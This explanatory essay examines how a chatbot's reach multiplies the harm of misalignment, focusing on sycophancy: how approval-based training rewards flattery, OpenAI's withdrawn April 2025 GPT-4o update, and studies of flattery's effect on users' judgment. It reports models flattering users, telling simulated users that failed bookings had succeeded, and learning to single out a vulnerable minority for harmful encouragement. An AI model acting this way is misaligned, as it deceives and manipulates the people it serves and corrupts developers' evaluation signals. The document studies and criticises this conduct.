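# When reach rather than capability makes a model's misalignment dangerous

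## What does it mean for reach, rather than capability, to make a model dangerous?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Two of the most popular are Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Each runs on an AI model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a reply. People use chatbots to draft emails and write code, and to ask about their health, money and marriages.

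Much of the worry about AI models concerns their *capability*, or what they can do, such as writing software or finding security flaws. A model that could walk a novice through making a dangerous virus would be a hazard even if only a handful of people used it. Such harm is *capability-driven*, meaning that it becomes possible only when a model can do something dangerous. Other failures need no special skill. A model that agrees with its users slightly too often does little damage with a thousand users, but the same model may do a great deal with a billion. The number of people who interact directly with a given model in a given period is its *reach*, and harm whose total size depends mainly on that number is *reach-driven*.

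Both kinds of harm can come from *misalignment*, a lasting tendency of a model to act against what its developers intend or its users' real interests require. Getting one date wrong is just a mistake, but a chatbot that regularly tells people their business plans are better than they are has a lasting tendency, and it will keep misleading other users in the same way. Such tendencies mostly come from training.

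### How developers train a chatbot

Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large amount of text and adjusts the numbers inside it so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has learned a lot of language and facts, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. The developer then trains it to imitate example answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and each one gets a score, the *reward signal*. Training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

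Nobody can score an answer by whether it turned out well for the user five years later, so developers score something easier to measure. Often they use a *preference model*, a second model trained to predict which response people will prefer. The score can also include user feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 note about an update the company had just withdrawn, mentions the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on ChatGPT's replies. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, whether or not those answers serve them, the score rewards pleasing answers.

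The number of a model's users matters so much because a bad habit acquired in training reaches all of them at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

### Who counts as a user

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose AI models among other things, treats risk as growing with both capability and reach, but it doesn't specify how to measure reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, proposes a definition. Reach is the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning that they give it some input and it responds.

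A person counts towards a model's reach if they use it directly, such as by typing into a chatbot, sending requests through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software call another), or uploading documents for the model to analyse. People who only encounter a model's output do not count. The study's examples include readers of an AI-written article who don't know where it came from, people scrolling through a feed that AI has sorted, and people whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Röttger and colleagues argue that if these people counted, every internet user would be in reach of every major model, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

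This seems right for their purpose, but it leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it themselves. When a teacher prepares a lesson with a chatbot, only the teacher is counted, even if thirty pupils sit through the lesson. Reach in this sense is best read as a minimum for the number of people a model affects.

The definition also concerns a single model, whereas most people only know products. OpenAI, for example, can run several models behind ChatGPT or swap one for another. Users often don't know which version they are talking to, which is one reason Röttger and colleagues doubt the reliability of surveys. They also reject public proxies such as download counts and search volume. They propose that large providers report how many people send a model more than a certain number of requests in a month, since only the company hosting the model can see this. A count of API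 customers alone would still be too low, possibly by a lot, because one customer may be a firm whose own app serves a million people.

### How many people use the largest chatbots

Companies announce user figures for products. ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to the OpenAI statements in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The weekly figure was still about 1.2 billion in early December, when OpenAI also announced more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The weekly audience has more than doubled since April 2025, when OpenAI put it at 500 million.

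Google's parent company, Alphabet, said on October 28, 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives the quarterly figures). A service's monthly count is normally larger than its weekly count, because someone who opens the app once a month appears in the monthly count but in only one of that month's weekly counts. Gemini's monthly figure therefore doesn't show that the two chatbots are nearly the same size.

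These numbers are best treated as rough. OpenAI's 2025 usage study counts signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, according to a footnote reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). A person who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. Nobody outside the company knows how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents, or whether OpenAI still counts the same way. However, the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app had one billion monthly users in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), so an outside estimate gives the same order of magnitude.

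Gemini's count probably misses people, because Google also puts its models into Search and sells access to them through APIs. Alphabet reports API traffic of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Tokens are the fragments of words that models process, so this figure doesn't show how many people use the models through APIs.

### Risks from reach and risks from capability

Röttger and colleagues call something a risk from reach if it is present only when people use a specific model widely. In their account, a chatbot influences what information its users see and how it looks to them, which gradually affects what each user knows and believes. Any one conversation might be inconsequential, but over millions of users the small effects could shift what a whole society takes to be true. A model does not have to be at the technological frontier for this to happen, since any reasonably capable language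 model can have biases.

They contrast this with the risk from frontier capabilities, which is that the best models may eventually enable new cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. There is no consensus on how likely that is or how bad it would be, but it could be catastrophic. They consider risks from reach less severe because reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes (a claim that other researchers dispute). But they think these risks are "almost certainly materialising right now", because so many people already use the models.

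Risks from reach arise from ordinary, benign use, while capability risks are tied more closely, though not entirely, to people with malicious intent. A developer therefore needs different methods to detect reach risks than to keep a model from helping criminals.

The study infers that models are "almost certainly" causing harm now because they are widely used and can be biased. It does not measure any harm, so the harm could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

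The second is the test of whether a risk would vanish without wide use. It works well for political bias, because a slanted chatbot with fifty users cannot move an election, but it works badly for other cases. A lonely person who gives up their friends for a chatbot is worse off even if nobody else uses it. Wide use changes how many people this happens to, so it makes more sense to define reach-driven harm by its total size, as above, than to require that each individual harm depend on wide use.

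### The arithmetic

A simple formula makes the comparison clearer:

*expected harm = users × exposures per user × chance of misbehaviour per exposure × chance that harm follows × severity*

An exposure is any occasion when the fault could appear, such as a conversation where someone asks for advice. The first factor is reach.

A hypothetical chatbot has 500 million weekly users, each of whom has 20 conversations a week in which the model could mislead them. The model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 such conversations, and 1 misbehaviour in 200 leaves the person seriously misled. Each user therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously misled in a given week (20 × 1/1,000 × 1/200). That risk is small for any one person, but across 500 million users it comes to 50,000 people every week.

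If the same model, with the same faults, had only 1,000 users, the expected number of cases would fall to 0.1 a week, or one person every ten weeks. To do as much total harm as it does with the larger audience, each case would have to be 500,000 times worse, because the larger audience is 500,000 times the size. If being seriously misled costs someone $200 on average with the larger audience, each case with the smaller one would have to cost $100 million.

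That is a lot of money, but it isn't absurd for a model that can break into a bank. Capability-driven harm can involve very few users and still be enormously severe, but the chance of it stays at zero until the model acquires the relevant skill. So the formula shows what someone would have to believe about severity in order to ignore reach, but it doesn't show that reach matters more than capability. The number of users has also grown. With 1.2 billion users and the same invented rate, the weekly figure would be 120,000.

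The second factor may be growing too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, over time, people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks. If the error rate per conversation stays the same, more conversations per person means more harm per person.

Multiplying averages only works if the factors are uncorrelated across people. Suppose half of the 500 million users have 2 relevant conversations a week and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misbehaviour harms them, while the other half have 38 conversations and a 9 in 1,000 chance. The averages are still 20 conversations and 1 in 200, but the expected number of people misled rises from 50,000 to 86,000 because the heaviest users are also the easiest to hurt. This could well be true of real chatbots, if lonely or distressed people talk to them for hours.

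The formula also counts harm without comparing it to what would have happened otherwise. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot might have got worse advice from a forum, or good advice from a nurse. And the formula adds up cases as if they were separate, so it leaves out effects that occur only because many people make the same mistake at the same time.

### Four harms that grow with reach

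*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model can be kind without being sycophantic, but its praise becomes a problem when, for example, a user with a weak business idea asks whether to quit their job for it.

*Emotional dependence* is reliance on a chatbot for support or companionship that crowds out other people or impairs daily life. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening is dependent in this sense only if their relationships or daily life suffer for it.

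*Persuasion drift* is the gradual movement of users' beliefs through repeated conversations, whether or not anyone intends to persuade them.

*Subtle bias* is a consistent slant in what a model says or leaves out, too slight to notice in a single answer. Röttger and colleagues give the examples of a model that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it and one that reinforces gender stereotypes in creative writing. They also worry that models that lean towards American cultural norms could make other societies more alike and serve some groups of users worse.

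Sycophancy and subtle bias are properties of a model that can cause dependence and drift in the people who use it. A biased model would make its users drift in the same direction. A sycophantic model would probably push each user further in the direction they already leaned, which could drive people apart without changing the average opinion.

### Where capability and reach meet

A model's capability can increase its reach. A more capable model is more useful, so it may attract more users and give each of them more reasons to come back. Voice is a plausible example. OpenAI says that 250 million people a week now use ChatGPT's voice features for dictation or spoken conversation. A more capable model may also be more persuasive, which would make its biased answers more likely to change someone's mind. In the formula, capability can therefore raise the number of users, the exposures per user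 and the chance that harm follows. It can also lower the risk, since a more capable model may make fewer plain mistakes.

Still, the most capable model may not be the one with the most users. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on the same day as the billion-user figure. Its chief executive called Carbon the company's strongest frontier model, and at first only a group of trusted cyber defenders could use it. Rijo reports that consumers can get Gemini 4 Argon, released earlier that month, only on paid plans, and that free accounts have been limited to the Flash-Lite model since October 9. Alphabet doesn't publish how many Gemini users pay, but roughly one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users does. Testing the strongest model most thoroughly is sensible if the worry is capability, but most of a company's users may never talk to that model.

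## Why do chatbots learn to flatter, and how did a flattering update pass its tests?

Sycophancy is a useful first case of a reach-driven harm because researchers have a fairly good idea of where it comes from. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. In April 2025 this helped produce a version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, even though it had done well on most of the company's tests.

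### From approval to agreement

A user might tell a chatbot, wrongly, that people use only a tenth of their brains, and ask what it thinks. One answer might correct the mistake, and another might confidently agree with it. To collect training data, the developer shows pairs of answers like these to human raters and records which one they prefer. Most raters will probably choose the correction, but some won't, because they believe the myth, can't check it, or find the correction a bit cold.

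The developer then trains a preference model on these choices. If raters pick the agreeing answer slightly more often when two answers are otherwise equally good, the preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Its training data shows which answer raters chose, but not whether they had a good reason.

Reinforcement learning can turn that slight advantage into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Preference models usually convert choices into scores so that the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. But reinforcement learning doesn't aim for a chatbot that agrees 55% of the time. It aims for the highest score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of an agreeing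 answer by

*e^(score gap / β)*

A chatbot that agreed half the time before training would then agree 88% of the time with β at 0.1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.05. These values are invented, and real answers are never equal in every other respect. Agreeing with a falsehood makes an answer less accurate, and preference models reward accuracy too, so the outcome depends on how much weight they give to agreement and to accuracy.

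Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early and detailed account of this process in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it. The assistants also backed down when users questioned correct answers. Claude 1.3 did this most often, wrongly admitting to a mistake on 98% of questions.

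To see whether human ratings could explain this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset that Anthropic had published. They had a language model label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

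Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had picked the most convincing sycophantic answer out of 4,096 attempts, so these numbers overstate the everyday problem, but they do show what could happen once a chatbot gets good at being convincing.

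The last step, reinforcement learning, gave less consistent results. Some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's training, but choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made other forms less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and the imitation of example answers probably contributed alongside approval-based training. Approval-based training evidently didn't remove the sycophancy, as it would have if the preference model had penalised it strongly.

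### Preference models and raters since then

Newer preference models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They kept only questions on which a preference model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Each model had ranked the correct answer first before the suggestion was added, so a failure to recognise the correct answer can't explain the result.

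They also tried a simple repair: finding the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to agreement and removing it. This worked fairly well on other faults, such as a bias about the length of answers. It failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other problem. A chatbot *should* agree with a user who is right, so the preference model has to reward agreement only when the user is right, which is much harder than ignoring agreement altogether.

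Another study complicates the idea that raters simply like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including the Anthropic one. In that collection, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points, with ties making up the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries to capture a range of values. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right.

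The differences between the collections may matter more than the averages. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers control who does the rating and what the raters are asked to judge, and it seems that both can change how much flattery the data contains.

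Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta picked 20 harmless-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, because an AI judge seemed likely to turn them into marking guides that favour agreement. They then trained a small model against guides that emphasised each value and guides that suppressed it. The guides that emphasised the values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This effect is modest, and the values were chosen to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

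### Training a model to be warm

A developer can also make a model sycophantic without using anyone's approval as a score. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the warmer replies: GPT-4o itself and four open models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

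The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often on all four, by an average of 7.43 percentage points overall and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so the relative increase was large, about 60% on average.

What the user wrote alongside the question also mattered:

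| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| An expression of admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap was widest when someone was both upset and wrong, and people often ask for advice in that state. The abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the table shows a smaller average increase on plain questions.

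Extra training alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

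The study doesn't establish how often this happens in commercial chatbots, whose training is more elaborate and may also reward accuracy. But it does make it look less safe to treat a chatbot's personality as a style that developers can adjust without changing the substance of its answers. People often soften bad news when they write warmly, so a model that learns to write warmly may learn to do that too.

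### Flattering only the people who like it

Ratings from paid workers offer some protection against flattery because the chatbot normally has no information about the person who will rate it. It can learn what pleases raters on average but can't adapt to each of them. When users give the feedback, the chatbot can adapt to each person, using what they revealed about themselves in the conversation before they clicked the thumbs-up.

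In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) experimented with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about habits such as drug use. In another, they asked for help with a booking that failed for technical reasons. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

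Real users aren't all like this, so the researchers made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only among the 2%. This maximises approval because each group gets the answer it likes.

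Mixing in standard safety data to prevent this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the training examples, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having another AI filter out harmful examples worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead. When only 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

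The experiment's obvious weakness is that a language model generated the users. Their descriptions also made the susceptible ones unusually easy to recognise, though the targeting persisted when the researchers made the descriptions less explicit. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small minority of users, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

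With a large user base, such a minority can include millions of people. The researchers chose 2% as a setting, not as an estimate of how many people are susceptible, but 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 24 million people, and even 0.1% would be 1.2 million. Reach may also make the targeting easier to learn. A chatbot with 1,000 users would have only 20 people in the 2% group, and their ratings might be too few to teach it anything. A chatbot with a billion users could collect a large number of ratings from that group.

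Averages also hide the problem. Suppose 80% of ratings are normally positive, and a new version raises that to 95% among the susceptible 2% of users while leaving everyone else's ratings unchanged. The overall figure rises by 0.3 points, which looks like a small improvement to the developer.

Later work has found a related effect that occurs even without training on user feedback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. That was the largest effect they measured, and many chatbots now have a memory feature that provides similar information. However, an earlier conversation with a different person also increased agreement, so part of the effect seems to come from personal context in general rather than from tailoring answers to the user.

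### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It had already made several changes to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. OpenAI's longest account of the April update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

The new version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though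 it had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before releasing the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. These results also looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

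In the third, more informal check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", staff who know how the model should behave spend time talking to it. Some testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their unease, even though it had published guidelines against sycophancy in its models. It gave more weight to the good metrics than to the testers' vague doubts and released the update.

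The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These tests make sense for harm that comes from a model's capabilities, but a model that tells millions of ordinary users what they want to hear could pass most of them.

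The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a four-day error reached a very large number of people.

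OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to block a launch over hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some releases early. It had said little about this update because it expected the effects to be small, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. In its first, shorter statement, OpenAI had also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

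### How well the company's account holds up

Later reporting supports this account in outline but makes the decision look worse. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Return rates had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

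The reporters' account of the warnings also differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss this problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's post would think the testers had just a vague feeling that something was wrong, when some of them had apparently identified the problem.

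OpenAI described the version it restored, a March update known as GG, as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include GG. The company kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the most extreme version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the problem.

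Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI's training on users' preferences went well beyond one faulty signal. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Versions that relied heavily on this method reportedly gained little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If so, the method made the model more popular without making it much more capable.

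GPT-4o remained in use for almost a year after the scandal. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model, but soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after some of them objected. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gives declining use as the official reason. But OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished.

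By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose GPT-4o on a given day, although that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for each new chat, so they really wanted this model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers can still use GPT-4o through the API, and ChatGPT's figures don't count the people who use those developers' products.

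### A flaw in the method or a lapse?

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, wrote that the company's biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its testers. On this view, the failure was mostly one of process. The testers had noticed the problem, and OpenAI could have tested for it, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI's primary reward signal had also been restraining the behaviour until other changes weakened that signal. The finding that raters in some settings barely favour agreement also fits this view, because it suggests that developers can train a model on approval without teaching it much flattery.

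Fortune (2025) reported that other experts saw no easy fix, and that fully dealing with sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. The preference models that Fein and colleagues tested a year later are evidence for this, as is the sycophancy of the version OpenAI restored. The A/B test is also evidence against blaming the release process alone. It measured roughly what the new reward signal had trained the model to get, which was users' approval, so a good result was very weak evidence that the approval was deserved.

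The lapse explains why OpenAI released the update, but not why the version users liked best also flattered them most. Approval-based training seems to keep pushing models toward flattery. Developers can resist this, since GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, but they have to keep working at it and may lose business as a result. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

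## What does a flattering chatbot do to its users' judgment?

If a chatbot agrees that people use only a tenth of their brains, anyone can look up the claim and find that it's false. It's harder to check a chatbot that takes a user's side in a family quarrel, because it usually has only the user's account and can flatter the user without saying anything untrue.

### Agreement without a false statement

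Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that she dropped her sister from a family holiday because her sister missed her birthday dinner without calling, and asks whether that was fair. The chatbot replies that it hurts when family let you down, that her reaction makes sense, and that she can choose who she travels with. All of this is reasonable, but Maya hasn't mentioned that her sister was working a double shift that day, and the chatbot hasn't asked what her sister would say. Maya ends the conversation surer that she was right and less likely to phone her sister.

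If the chatbot had told Maya that the sister's ticket was refundable when it wasn't, a tester could have caught the error by reading the airline's terms. Fact-checking tests need an answer key, and none exists for whether Maya was fair. If Maya had said she thought she had done something wrong, and the chatbot had replied that she did what was right for her, a test could even have counted the reply as not sycophantic because it contradicted her, although it told her what she hoped to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, use the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim.

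*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT called the user's feelings completely justified and praised their bravery. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, and that following ChatGPT's advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict.

### Eleven models compared with human advisers

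To measure how common this is, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages. Another model then judged whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or explicitly declined to. The *action endorsement rate* is the share of affirming replies among those that took an explicit position.

The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, with answers from Reddit users or professional columnists. These human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* interprets this to mean that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view.

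However, the gap of 49 is in percentage points. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the rates listed for each model average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The 49 seems to be an average of the gaps for the three sets of messages, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

These rates leave out most of the replies, because between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice questions were neutral or only implicitly affirming. Counting every reply, the preprint's figures imply that the models explicitly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time, compared with about 12% for people. The difference in criticism is larger. People explicitly declined to endorse the action in 19% of replies, while the models did so in only about 3%.

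The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The human rate is zero only because the researchers picked posts that way, and a model that answered at random would have cleared about half of the posters, so poor moral judgment could produce the same result.

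The third set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when one sent documents. The models endorsed 47% of these actions on average. In the preprint, the rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The tests took place between March and August 2025, so current chatbots may do better or worse.

### Three experiments on users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments (with hypotheses and planned analyses published in advance) with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one conflict, a man told his parents about his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering in his brother's home, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants given this conflict read a reply that either took the man's side or told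 him he was in the wrong, as the Reddit community had.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Given the same conversations, ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as the flattering version did.

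Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better, or changing something about themselves. The table shows how much the flattering reply changed the average rating compared with the critical reply. Most scales ran from 1 to 7, but the trust scale ran from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
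|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had an opinion, but an eight-turn chat with the flattering chatbot still made them about 25% surer that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

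Changing the chatbot's tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling them that a human or an AI had written the reply also made no detectable difference, although they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI. One possible explanation is that flattering replies keep attention on the user. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of the flattering chatbot's messages encouraged people to consider the other person's perspective.

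These results may not show that flattery damaged people's judgment. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point gap could mean that flattery made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

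### A neutral comparison and a three-week trial

An overlapping team later added the neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which covers five studies with 3,075 people. To make a neutral chatbot, they took an ordinary GPT-4o reply and removed the validating language in a second step.

Some of the expected harm to judgment didn't appear. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The longest study assigned 1,364 people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship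 or neglecting sleep. The flattered group felt surer of their views than the challenged group but not detectably surer than the neutral group, and their intellectual humility didn't differ from the neutral group's.

This suggests that much of the gap in the *Science* experiments may come from the effect of criticism rather than praise. The evidence is indirect, because the newer studies didn't ask people whether they had been in the right or would apologise. Comparing a chatbot with a critical adviser is also fairly realistic, since about three in five human advisers who took an explicit position in the advice dataset declined to endorse what the person had done. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a blunt friend misses that criticism, even if the chatbot's praise has no effect.

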